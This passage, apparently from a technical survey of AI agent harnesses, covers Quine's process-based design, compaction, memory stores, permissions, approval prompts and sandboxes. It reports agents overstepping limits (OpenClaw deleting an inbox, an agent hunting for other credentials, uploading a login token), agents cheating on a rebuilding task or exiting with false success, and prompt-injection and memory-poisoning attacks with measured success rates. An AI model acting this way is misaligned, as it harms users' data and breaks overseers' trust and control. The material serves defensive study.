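To study how developers use these frameworks, Wang and colleagues classified the problems in 8,710 discussion threads from agent projects on GitHub. They then compared ten frameworks using 11,910 threads from projects that used them. About half of those threads concerned LangChain.

About 22% of the failures involved tasks that didn't end properly. In some cases, tools or agents kept calling each other until they reached a repetition limit. Agents in a shared conversation also sent duplicate replies or kept exchanging messages after finishing the task. A fixed chain can't do this because it has a last step. An operating system can end a process that runs too long, but it can't determine whether the process has finished the user's task.

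Another 26% of the problems, such as permission errors and request limits, involved connections to outside services. Conflicts between software versions accounted for 24%. For example, versions 0.2 and 0.4 of AutoGen, a framework in which agents work by talking to each other, were incompatible. Performance problems, including agents that lost track of long conversations, made up 16%. These percentages are rough, since the paper's introduction gives different numbers for some of the same categories.

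The complaints about LangChain resemble the story of the 2006 loan program. More than 78% of developers who discussed the matter said LangChain and AutoGen helped them build a first version quickly. But about 42% said LangChain's many layers slowed them down when they needed something complex or unusual, and some described going through seven layers of code to make one change. Other developers wanted frameworks to do more, and one wrote, "such a common requirement, but I have to reinvent the wheel".

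People usually start a thread when something has gone wrong, so the study shows which problems developers discuss, not how often agents fail. A language model did most of the initial classification, and the projects date from July 2025 or earlier. Some of the problems are also not evidence of an inner-platform effect. Version conflicts affect any software that depends on fast-changing libraries, and the outside service sets its own request limits.

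### Quine

Frameworks such as LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI typically run all their agents inside one operating-system process, so a crash in one agent can affect the others. *Quine* (Ke, March 2026) argues that such frameworks rebuild what the operating system already provides, using error handlers instead of separate memory, their own schedulers instead of the kernel's, and internal message queues instead of pipes.

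Ke's program, also called Quine, runs each agent as an ordinary process. It follows POSIX, the standard that defines how Unix-like systems behave, and matches each part of an agent to something that every process already has:

| Part of the agent | Operating-system feature |
|---|---|
| Identity | process ID |
| Mission | command-line arguments |
| Data to work on | standard input |
| Finished work | standard output |
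| Error messages and progress reports | standard error |
| Success or failure | exit status (0 means success) |
| Working memory | the process's memory |
| Short notes for child agents or a later restart | environment variables |
| Long-term storage | files |

An agent can therefore take its place among ordinary commands. This line counts the complaints about late delivery in a file of customer reviews, provided that each review is on its own line:

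```sh
cat reviews.txt | ./quine "Keep only complaints about late delivery" | wc -l
```

The first command sends the reviews to Quine, which passes on the ones that match, and `wc -l` counts them. No framework connects the three programs. A shell script can also start a second agent only if the first exits with status 0. But the model sets that status, so the first agent may exit with 0 even when it has failed.

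The model has four tools. `sh` runs a shell command. `fork` delegates work by starting a child agent with its own mission and context. `exec` lets an agent restart its program with an empty context when the current one is nearly full. The agent first saves its progress in environment variables or files. The process ID, mission and open data streams stay the same, so connected programs can carry on as before. `exit` ends the agent and reports success or failure.

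Ke tested delegation by giving an agent eight turns to find the one meaningful file among 1,000. The agent started ten children, some of which started their own, for 36 sessions in all. Ke tested renewal by giving agents texts of up to 279,000 tokens to search. One run needed nine restarts. Agents that read the text as a stream and renewed themselves succeeded on all eight samples, while a version that loaded each text whole failed on five.

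Ke presents these runs as signs that the design works, and doesn't claim that Quine completes tasks better than other frameworks. Quine's benefits come from the kernel, which stops agents from reading or damaging each other's memory and decides when each process runs. Administrators can use their usual tools to stop an agent, cap its memory or limit its access to files and the network. The main program is only about 3,100 lines long, not counting the code for connecting to different companies' models.

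The kernel can't do everything a harness does. It can cap the processor time of an agent's process, but the model usually runs on another company's servers, which charge for tokens, so Quine sets its own limits on turns and context length. Agents also have separate memory but can access the same files by default, so a child agent that follows an injected instruction could damage its parent's work unless someone sets up stricter permissions.

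Ke describes two more needs that the process model doesn't meet. First, an agent needs to see the information relevant to its task. A debugging agent needs error logs and failing tests, while a planning agent needs deadlines and goals. File permissions can control which files an agent may open, but they can't express which information is relevant. Second, an agent may want to reverse its changes to some files but remember why they failed. Restoring an earlier state of the whole system would erase that memory too, so Ke wants "rollback without amnesia". Ke also mentions that POSIX can't represent the steps of an agent's reasoning, and that POSIX processes belong to a single machine.

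Quine shows that part of an orchestrator's work meets the first condition of the four-part test, because the host can already isolate, start and stop agents. A framework that builds its own version of these functions therefore needs a good reason. Ke acknowledges that such frameworks offer faster development and many ready-made connections to other software. The operating system has no function for dividing a task or judging what is relevant, so a framework that does either duplicates nothing.

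### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted data

A kernel uses a fixed policy to choose which process runs next, based on factors such as each process's priority and how much processor time it has already had. The contents of a document can't change that policy. An agent chooses its next step based on the text in its context, which may include text from an attacker, as in the calendar attack.

Quine addresses part of this problem by sending the mission and the data through separate channels. The mission goes into the system message, which outranks the data, but both end up in the same context, so the separation is only advisory. Ke says the separation may reduce some risks but does not fully guarantee security.

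A stronger method is to fix the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. Suppose a user asks an agent to email today's schedule to a colleague, Ana. A planner that sees only this request writes three steps: read the calendar, summarize it and send the summary to Ana. The harness allows only those steps. If a calendar event contains an instruction to send the company's files to a stranger, the harness blocks that action even if the model tries to obey.

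The harness has to enforce the plan for this to work. In Starace's planner-executor design, the model wrote its plan without access to any tools, so no web page could influence it. The executor then received the plan as text and could call any tool. The plan was only advisory, so an injected instruction could have led the executor to abandon it. Starace measured accuracy but did not test for such attacks.

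Fixed chains offer the same protection as an enforced plan. In the overdue-bills example, a customer's message might cause the model to write a strange reminder, but it can't add a refund to a chain that has no refund step. A graph protects slightly less, because an attacker's text may influence which permitted arrow the program follows. An outside planner can be worth having even when the model plans better, because it provides a guarantee that the model can't. In that case, the third and fourth conditions of the inner-platform test both fail.

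A fixed plan restricts which actions the agent takes, but not all the data those actions use. The attacker in the calendar example could still add a false meeting to the summary that Ana receives. If the user had asked the agent to email whoever organized the next meeting, the address would come from the calendar, and the attacker might be able to choose it. CaMeL also applies rules to the data passed to each call.

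An agent can't plan some tasks completely in advance. If it is asked to handle anything urgent in an inbox, it must read the messages before it can plan a response. The developer can allow a few actions beforehand, such as drafting a reply or adding a calendar reminder. If the agent needs to do anything else, the harness can ask the user to approve a new plan. By then the model has read the messages, so the new plan may include steps that an attacker suggested in them.

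## Memory layers, compaction and saved sessions

Agents need to remember things from one session to the next, so the harness has to store them. If it stored nothing, an instruction hidden in an email could do no harm after the session ended.

### Five ways to keep information

Suppose a company's agent spends the day chasing unpaid bills. In the morning, the finance manager tells it that Ana Ruiz pays in instalments and that it must ask before emailing any customer. The harness can store the fact and the restriction in five ways.

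While the manager's message is in the context, the model receives its exact words at every step. The message stays there until the session ends or the context fills up.

**Compaction.** Harnesses usually compact the context when it is 90–95% full, replacing old messages with a model-written summary (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, 2026). Some also replace the results of old tool calls with a placeholder. After compaction, the restriction remains in the context only if the summary includes it.

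The agent or the user writes notes in a text file, and the harness loads the file at the start of the next session. The assistants that Pirch and colleagues studied ask the user questions after installation and keep the answers, such as how to address the user, in files like this.

**A vector store.** A long notes file would fill the context, so a vector store retrieves only the notes that seem relevant. An embedding model turns each note into a vector, a list of numbers, and gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The store does the same with the current request and compares the two, often by their cosine similarity:

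cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The harness puts the highest-scoring notes, perhaps the top ten, into the context. The request "chase Ruiz for the balance" can therefore retrieve the note "Ana pays in instalments", even though they share no words. If that note ranks eleventh, the harness leaves it out and reports no error.

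The harness saves the full list of messages to disk as a transcript. The user can reopen the session, and an agent with a shell can search the file like any other.

Dedicated memory products usually combine a store with a model that decides what goes into it. According to *HEAMS* (2026), a benchmark of such products, Mem0 uses a model to extract short facts from a conversation and then add, update, remove or ignore records.

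### MemGPT and virtual memory

In 2023 Charles Packer and colleagues presented MemGPT, which openly copied virtual memory, an operating system's way of giving programs more memory than the machine has. The kernel divides memory into pages, often 4,096 bytes each. When memory runs short, it moves pages to disk if no program has used them recently. If a program tries to read one of those pages, the processor interrupts the program, the kernel loads the page, and the program continues as if nothing had happened.

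MemGPT treats the context like a computer's memory. Letta's *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2025), from the company behind MemGPT and its successor, explains that agents themselves manage what stays in the context and what goes to outside stores. The notes in *Letta (MemGPT)* compare one of these stores, archival memory, to a disk. The agent uses one function to insert text into it and another to search it. When the message history grows too long, the harness summarizes it and moves the older messages to a second store.

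| | Virtual memory | MemGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Limited space | the machine's memory | the context |
| Larger space | disk | outside stores |
| What brings data back | the kernel, whenever a program needs it | the model, if it decides to search |
| What comes back | the same bytes | search results, with a summary in place of the rest |

Paging always returns the same bytes, but a summary leaves some things out and may change others, so that "pays in instalments" becomes "has paid". MemGPT reduces this risk by keeping the older messages, but the model still has to search for them. When a program tries to read a missing page, the kernel loads it first, whereas a model can write an email to Ana Ruiz with no sign that a relevant message is missing, and the summary may give it no reason to search.

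Salle and colleagues tested whether agents benefit from a complete copy of their context. Before each compaction, their harness saved the context to a file and gave the agent the file's location. On PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce machine-learning research, the copy made little difference to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The test used only three research papers. The agents' code was also already on disk, so they had less to recover than an agent would after a long conversation with a user.

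### Memory products, plain files and ordinary search

File systems and databases already store, find and delete text. Memory products often run on top of them. For example, Zep's memory software can use the graph database Kuzu. Such a product mainly adds a model's judgement about what to record and how to organize it. The value of this addition depends on how much better agents remember with it.

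Much of the published evidence comes from companies with a stake in the results. *KV-LTM* (2026), a paper on another memory design, labels the papers introducing Mem0 and Zep as written by their vendors. Microsoft reports that its Memora system beats Mem0, plain retrieval and putting the whole history in the context, while using up to 98% fewer tokens. Letta, by contrast, tested its own product's file feature by simply storing conversations in a file. It reports a score of 74.0% on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, and says this beat specialized memory libraries.

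He, Zhoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Tax*, made a broader comparison. They tested 11 memory systems with three models on three benchmarks. The alternative was plain retrieval, which cuts the raw history into chunks and uses a vector store to find the most relevant ones. These are the scores with GPT-5.6 Luna, in percent:

| | LongMemEval | PersonaMem-v2 | MINT-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context | 84.0 | 43.6 | 39.7 |
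| Plain retrieval, two searches | 90.0 | 48.4 | 34.5 |
| Best memory system | 84.0 | 45.9 | 38.4 |
| Worst memory system | 63.0 | 38.2 | 22.9 |

Across all models and benchmarks, a memory system beat plain retrieval in only 9 of 99 comparisons. The largest gains came on MINT-Eval, where many questions require combining scattered facts. He et al. note that some common benchmarks favour plain retrieval because most of their questions are about something a person said in one place.

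They also traced individual facts from the conversations into the stores. One system, Memory-R2, kept 73% of the sampled facts intact, lost part or most of 21%, and had no record of the remaining 7%. Facts that survived could still be harder to find because the system had split them up, reworded them or mixed them with unrelated material.

*MemoryTax* (Peng, 2026), a separate study with a similar name, compared Mem0 and Zep with coding agents that searched the raw conversation in a single file. With GPT-4o-mini, an old and weak model, Mem0 answered 78% of 152 questions correctly, while the model alone answered 74% with the whole conversation in its context. With Claude Opus 5.5, both of these methods scored 95%, and Pi, one of the coding agents, scored 99%. Most of Pi's lead came from photo captions that only the coding agents could read. On the 88 questions that didn't involve photos, Pi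 scored 100% and Mem0 scored 99%.

The difference in cost was larger. Building Mem0's store with Claude Opus 5.5 cost $25.88, before any questions were answered, while Pi answered all the questions for $6.95. Peng also had models read each other's stores. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 87% with the Zep store it had written but 45% with one written by GPT-4o-mini, so a better model could not recover what a weaker one had left out. Peng used one conversation and ran each combination once, so small differences mean little.

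An ordinary database also does well on coding tasks. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) gave agents access to the history of real software projects through 29 memory systems. A baseline that used the full-text search in SQLite, a free database, scored 50.0% on 150 tasks. Tencent's dedicated memory system scored 51.3%, a difference of two tasks in a single run.

Mem0's *Your AI Agent's Memory Is Just a File. That's the Problem* makes the vendor's case against plain files. It concedes that a developer can open a text file and see exactly what the agent knows, but says files suit only memory that is small, rarely changes, has a single writer and needs no searching. The results with Pi weaken the point about searching, at least for a conversation of 419 messages, but the point about several writers is stronger.

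### How compaction loses instructions

These benchmarks measure how well an agent answers questions, not whether a memory layer keeps the guarantees of a file system or database, such as integrity. A store has integrity if its contents stay as their author wrote them until someone authorized changes them, and compaction can break this even without an attacker.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete. The agent deleted her entire inbox, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it, according to Goldman's Fortune article *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026). The OECD's AI incident database entry, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

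In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue wrote that she had told the agent, "don't action until I tell you to". She said this had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction. She was not certain that this was the full explanation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had earlier removed instructions to "be proactive" from the agent's files and might have missed one.

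In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in 100 sessions with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Before compaction, the agent never deleted an email without approval. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the approval requirement. Repeating the requirement right after compaction reduced the number to 13, so the agent sometimes disobeyed even an instruction it had just received.

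In a wider test, Wang and colleagues placed restrictions in long histories and found that, on average, only 17% survived summarization. Most of the models that wrote the summaries were small open-weight ones, and some of the histories joined unrelated conversations, so a leading coding agent would probably preserve more.

Salle and colleagues used stronger models. Their agents had to rebuild a program under three rules: no copying the original, no using the internet and no wrapping the original in new code. The harness prompted them for a summary that included any lasting constraints, but on average the first summary still left out about one of the three rules, and the tenth left out about two. Each summary builds on the previous one, so a rule that is left out once rarely comes back. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.5 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.8 and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped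 2.7.

In 44 real coding sessions, the summaries lost 6% of the users' descriptions of what to build, but 37% of their instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what it is building from the files it has already written, but an instruction such as "don't touch the payment code" may exist only in the conversation.

This evidence doesn't show that the agents then broke the rules. In the program-rebuilding test, the cheating began before the first compaction. Chen (2026) measured the effect on behaviour directly in *Governance Decay*. Seven models each received a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, then a long series of harmless tasks, and finally a request that would break the rule. No model broke the rule while it was still in the context, but after compaction the models broke it in 30% of runs. Three other models checked 81 of the compacted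 histories to see whether the summary had kept the rule. The agent never broke the rule when the summary had kept it, but broke it 40% of the time when the summary had dropped it.

Violations rose most for company rules such as a spending limit, by 50 percentage points. They rose by only 6 points for things that models tend to refuse anyway, such as revealing a customer's social security number. Which model wrote the summary also mattered more than which model continued from it. GLM-5.1 broke company rules in 7% of runs when it continued from its own summaries, and in 53% when it continued from DeepSeek's.

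Chen's harness limited summaries to 15 words, which made the problem worse. Raising the limit to 300 words cut violations from 28% to 7%. Copying the rule unchanged into every new context was simpler and eliminated violations, using about 47 tokens. Rules in the system message were also preserved, because the harness kept that message when it compacted the rest.

A copied rule is still advisory, as Wang and colleagues' 13 sessions show. If the harness itself asked the user to approve each deletion, a summary could not remove that check.

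### Memory poisoning

An attacker can also break a store's integrity through memory poisoning, which means getting malicious text into a store from which an agent later takes facts or instructions. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one with memory might save the claim as the user's preference and apply it to every invoice from then on.

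To measure this, Yang and colleagues gave agents sequences of ordinary office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Each task was a new session with an empty context, and only the memory system carried information forward. The researchers added malicious text to one tool result in the first session and did not intervene again. They compared five memory systems on 93 sequences of 3 to 35 tasks, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent.

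They then repeated the test with stronger attacks, using malicious text that another model had revised over several rounds to suit each memory system. The last two columns show how often the attack succeeded in at least one later task.

| Memory system | Malicious text entered memory | Later task affected | Later task affected, revised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 46% | 71% |
| Memora | 98% | 39% | 67% |
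| Graphiti | 98% | 25% | 30% |
| Letta | 99% | 17% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 15% | 40% |

Several of the researchers work at Microsoft, which also makes Memora, but Memora was one of the two most vulnerable systems.

The systems differed partly in how much information they lost. Mem0 stored the malicious text less often, possibly because its model reduced each session to a few facts. In one banking run, Graphiti stored the text word for word, but its search didn't return it. Losing information can therefore make these systems harder to poison, but only by chance.

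Poisoning was less effective when the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, which competed with the malicious text for a place in the search results. In that case, it affected at most 5% of later tasks, and none with Letta. But with Memora, at least one later task went wrong in 45% of sequences. Two or three successful attacks in a long series can be enough to do serious damage.

### Where a note came from

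Poisoning would be easier to prevent if a harness could distinguish the manager's instructions from a stranger's. This requires provenance, a record of where each piece of information came from.

An operating system records little of this. It stores each file's owner and the time of the last change, but an agent writes all its notes under the same account, whether the words came from the user or from a web page. Zou, Guo and colleagues (*AgentKernel*, 2026) point out that when an agent writes a file based on a poisoned note, the kernel receives an ordinary, permitted request. They use this to argue for their own operating system, which would label data and track those labels as the agent uses it.

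More simply, a harness can keep notes in an ordinary database with a column for the source, and refuse to load instructions that came from an email. The harness must fill in that column itself, because a model that has just read a malicious email might name the user as the source. The column becomes less useful once a model has merged several messages into one note. If a summary combines the manager's restriction with a customer's email, the column can list both sources but not which words came from each.

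According to *Letta (MemGPT)*, Letta is moving towards keeping memories as files in another existing tool, Git, the version-control system programmers use for code. Git records every change, so a user could see when a suspicious note appeared and restore the earlier version. But if the agent makes all the changes, Git doesn't show whose words the agent was copying.

### Access, deletion and simultaneous changes

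**Access by task.** An agent that chases unpaid bills doesn't need the notes it made while booking the manager's medical appointment. Yang and colleagues tested five systems with different kinds of task sharing one memory. In four of them, malicious text that targeted one kind of task also affected others, though less often.

The host platform can separate tasks. A harness could give each task its own account and folder, or use PostgreSQL's row-level security, which limits the rows that each database user can read. Memory shared across all tasks loses this protection. Sharing is sometimes justified, since the user's address may be useful in every task, but the harness could share the address without sharing the medical notes.

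Where a harness does restrict access to files, it may enforce the restriction weakly. In all four assistants that Pirch and colleagues examined, the code that controls file access runs with the same privileges as the code that handles incoming messages. An attacker who takes over the message-handling code may therefore be able to switch off the file access controls.

**Deletion.** Suppose Ana Ruiz asks the company to erase her details. In a database, one `DELETE` command removes every row with her customer number, and later queries can't return them. Copies may remain in backups, but the administrator knows where those are.

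Deletion in a memory product can depend on a model. *HEAMS* connects its benchmark to Letta by messaging a Letta agent with each request to store, recall or delete information. To delete what is stored about Ana Ruiz, the agent has to find every note about her, including any that don't mention her by name. This is one way of using Letta, and it doesn't show how often deletion fails.

Information is harder to delete from any memory that a model rewrites, because copies can remain elsewhere. Ana Ruiz's details may also be in summaries, linked notes and saved transcripts. Yang and colleagues found that malicious text spread in all five systems, for example when an agent acted on a poisoned note and then saved a record of what it had done. Deleting the original note would leave that record in place.

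**Simultaneous changes.** Suppose two sub-agents read the same notes file at the same time. One adds that Ana Ruiz has paid, the other adds that Ben Cole has moved, and each writes back the whole file. The second write erases the first change, an error programmers call a lost update.

Databases can prevent lost updates with transactions, which make one change wait for the other or fail with an error. File systems offer locks, but these usually work only if every program uses them, and a model that edits a file with a shell command probably won't. Mem0 is therefore right that plain text files suit a single writer, but several writers could use a database and may not need a memory product. Steinder and Franke say the platform should keep memory consistent when several agents use it at once, because an agent's own code can't guarantee this.

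### What similarity search and summarizing excuse

The main defence of memory layers is that they do things no file system can. A file system finds files by name, not by meaning, and it can't shorten a day's conversation to a page. Virtual memory doesn't help either, because the context limit comes from the model and adding memory to the machine doesn't raise it. The host doesn't offer these functions, so they don't meet the first condition of the four-part test.

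This excuses some loss of integrity, since a summary can't contain everything and a search by meaning will sometimes miss a relevant note. But it doesn't excuse passing a user's restrictions through the summary when the harness could copy them word for word. Wang and colleagues copied them with a separate program that picks out restrictions before compaction and adds them to the new context. It preserved more than 90% of them without changing the model that wrote the summary. The harness can also keep the original messages after summarizing, since a transcript takes up little disk space.

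The defence also covers part of the provenance problem, because no host platform tracks which sentence in a model's summary came from a stranger. But recording a note's source before a model rewrites it needs only an extra column.

Searching by meaning doesn't justify weaker access control, deletion or protection against lost updates. These features don't depend on how a store searches its contents, and databases have offered them for decades. Some databases now search by meaning too. The pgvector extension lets PostgreSQL keep vectors in an ordinary table, where its usual permissions, transactions and `DELETE` command apply. As with the hospital records and `jsonb`, a separate store may now duplicate the host.

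A memory product that replaces these functions with a model's judgement therefore fits the inner-platform effect, unless better recall makes up for the loss. For most products in He and colleagues' tests, it didn't. An agent that keeps its notes in plain files doesn't fit, because it uses the host's own storage. If several agents write to the same notes, though, a database would be safer.

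## Permissions: rules in the prompt, checks in tools, and sandboxes

Suppose the agent that chases unpaid bills runs on the finance manager's computer. It needs to read a folder of invoices and email customers, but it has no reason to open the payroll file on the same disk. The company can put that restriction in four places:

| Place | What applies the rule | What it covers | If an attacker misleads the model |
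|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence in the prompt | the model | anything a sentence can describe | the rule may have no effect |
| A check inside one tool | the tool's code | calls to that tool | the check still works, but the model can use another tool |
| An approval request | the harness, which waits for the user's answer | actions that trigger a request | the rule holds only if the user notices the problem |
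| A sandbox | the operating system | every program that starts inside it | the rule holds, but the model can misuse whatever the sandbox allows |

The sentence in the prompt is an advisory rule, like Yue's instruction to OpenClaw not to act without her approval. The prompt is also the easiest place to put a loosely worded restriction such as "don't discuss salaries". The other three can stop an action from outside the model, but they don't cover the same routes to the payroll file.

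### Why a check in a file tool does not bind the shell

A harness might give the model this tool for reading files:

```python
def read_file(path):
    real_path = resolve_links(path)
    if not is_inside(real_path, "/finance/invoices"):
        return "Access denied"
    return open(real_path).read()
```

If the model calls this tool to read the payroll file, the tool returns "Access denied", however persuasive the text that misled the model. A link inside the invoices folder could point to a file elsewhere, so Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns developers to follow links before checking the path.

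Many agents also have a shell tool. If the model uses it to run `cat`, a standard program that prints a file, the shell starts a new process, which tries to open the payroll file. The path check never runs, because it exists only inside `read_file`. The kernel checks the file's permissions and opens it, because the manager's account may read it. Neither check malfunctioned, but the one in the tool fails Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor always be invoked.

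The harness could inspect each shell command before running it, but the text of a command can reveal little about its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The chip company NVIDIA likewise says that a harness can examine a tool call before it runs, but can't see or control what any program started by that call does. Li and colleagues tested checks of this kind in existing coding agents.

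A sandbox can have the opposite gap. In Claude Code, the operating system restricts shell commands and any programs they start, but according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the built-in tools for reading and editing files run outside the sandbox and rely on Claude Code's own permission rules. Claude Code combines the paths from both sets of rules, so a rule that denies the file tool access to payroll also applies to sandboxed commands.

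### The authority an agent inherits

When the manager starts an agent, the operating system normally runs it under the manager's account, as it does with any other program. The kernel doesn't treat the agent as a separate user, so by default the agent can read the manager's private documents and saved login keys, and change or delete any file the manager can. A word processor has the same permissions, but its developers wrote its behaviour in advance, while an agent's behaviour depends on the text it reads.

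An agent can misuse this authority even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the company's internal log. One agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to a shared computing cluster. Another attempted changes to a live database. In another example, an agent whose login failed partway through a task began searching the machine's settings for other credentials. The operating system would not block the search, because the engineer was allowed to read those files.

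Anthropic also tested what happens when someone deceives the user. In February 2026, a researcher on its security team tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like ordinary setup instructions. One step sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed this step in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and outgoing connections work in this situation. A defence that compares the agent's actions with the user's instructions does not detect the attack, because the instruction came from the user.

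*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines privilege escalation for agents as any action outside the smallest set needed for the user's request. By this definition, an agent that opens the payroll file while following up on a bill has escalated its privileges, even though the kernel permitted it. Ji and colleagues concede that this smallest set is often not known in advance, so giving the agent access to the whole account is the easy choice.

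Developers can reduce the inherited authority by keeping credentials away from the agent. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a web version of Claude Code that keeps the real GitHub credential outside the sandbox. The agent has a limited credential that works only with Anthropic's relay. The relay checks each request, for example that the agent is sending code to the branch the user chose, before adding the real credential. Cloudflare's bindings use the same idea for API keys.

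The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 also involved an AI tool. Binance's *Security Incident Update* (30 October) said that an engineer's compromised laptop may have let the attacker reach a service container and submit withdrawals. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports Binance's later account, in which the hackers also used a tampered developer tool and an internal AI tool. These facts don't establish what the AI tool had permission to do, or whether narrower permissions would have prevented the theft.

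### Approval requests and fatigue

An approval request lets someone who knows the task's purpose make the decision, but this works only if that person reads the request. A manager who reads it can see that an agent chasing unpaid bills has no reason to access payroll, which no general rule about files could express as well.

Anthropic's earlier posts reported that Claude Code users approve about 93% of permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. The high rate alone is weak evidence that users aren't paying attention, since most requests are probably harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. They may have more reasons to change a plan, but they may also pay less attention to small, frequent requests.

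Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on a coding task without knowing what the study measured. Partway through, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They worked in a test environment, so they may have been less careful than with their own files. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces manual approval.

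*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, an independent study, describes the same habit. It analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the files. Some reports fell into both groups. The study covers only cases where damage was reported, so these numbers don't measure how often automatic approval goes wrong.

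In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, participants said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. Several had also seen agents do more than asked while staying inside the permitted folder, which carefully reviewing a request for folder access doesn't prevent.

Users who tire of approval requests can change their settings to stop them permanently. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a request. Anthropic reports that 5% had allowed every command and another 43% had allowed any program in a language such as Python, which has nearly the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

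An attacker can exploit fatigue by causing many approval requests. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated a person who sometimes misreads requests. The attack always succeeded without limits on repeated requests, and succeeded 45–60% of the time with them. The exact rates depend on how the researchers modelled the person. On ordinary tasks, their approval designs averaged 0.75 requests per task because only selected actions required approval. This reduces fatigue, but the approval system doesn't protect against actions that don't trigger a request.

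Better approval requests could help too. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, finds that most requests in commercial products show only a raw command on one line. Some products show the proposed changes to a file or ask for approval of a whole plan, which gives the user more information to judge by. The survey also warns that clicking "always allow" quietly widens what the agent can do.

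### A model as the approver

Anthropic's main response to fatigue is auto mode, in which another model reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. Reading files and editing inside the project don't need review. For riskier actions, such as shell commands, a quick first check blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second check uses reasoning to review whatever the first one blocked. If the second check also blocks the action, Claude tries another approach or prompts the user. After three such blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

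To make the reviewer harder to mislead, Anthropic shows it only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. An instruction hidden in a web page therefore doesn't reach the reviewer directly, but it can still mislead the agent, which writes the actions the reviewer sees.

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands they saw. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted, auto mode did worse, missing 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorize overwriting the project's history. Anthropic says auto mode is a clear improvement over turning checks off, but arguably a step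 backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, tried 72 prompt injections ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate was only 0.09% when Anthropic's latest models ran without permission checks, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. Codex's automatic reviewer made a clearer difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 6% with the reviewer.

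### Sandboxes that the operating system enforces

Developers of coding agents largely use the operating system's sandboxing features instead of building their own. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both use Seatbelt on macOS. On Linux, Claude Code uses bubblewrap, a program that sets up namespaces. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) describes Codex on Linux as combining Landlock, a kernel feature that restricts file access, with seccomp, which here blocks network system calls. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* says the company chose a sandbox over building "extremely granular allowlist functionality". Using the operating system's sandbox avoids the inner-platform effect because the operating system performs the checks, as it does for Chromium's renderers.

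When Claude Code runs a sandboxed command, the kernel applies the file restrictions to the command and to every program it starts. By default, these programs can write only inside the current project. They can reach the internet only through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that blocks unapproved domains. If a command needs a new domain, the harness asks the user to approve it.

A sandbox needs to restrict both file and network access. If it limited only file access, a misled agent could send out whatever it was allowed to read. If it limited only network access, the agent could change files that other programs run later, and those programs could do what the agent was blocked from doing. Zed, a code editor with a similar sandbox, blocks agents from writing to a project's `.git` folder because the folder can hold scripts that Git runs outside the sandbox.

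A sandbox can also reduce fatigue. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut permission requests in Claude Code by 84%, since commands that stay inside the boundary no longer need approval. This is a vendor's figure and doesn't measure safety by itself, but having fewer decisions to make should help users if attention falls as requests increase, as it did among the 1,053 testers.

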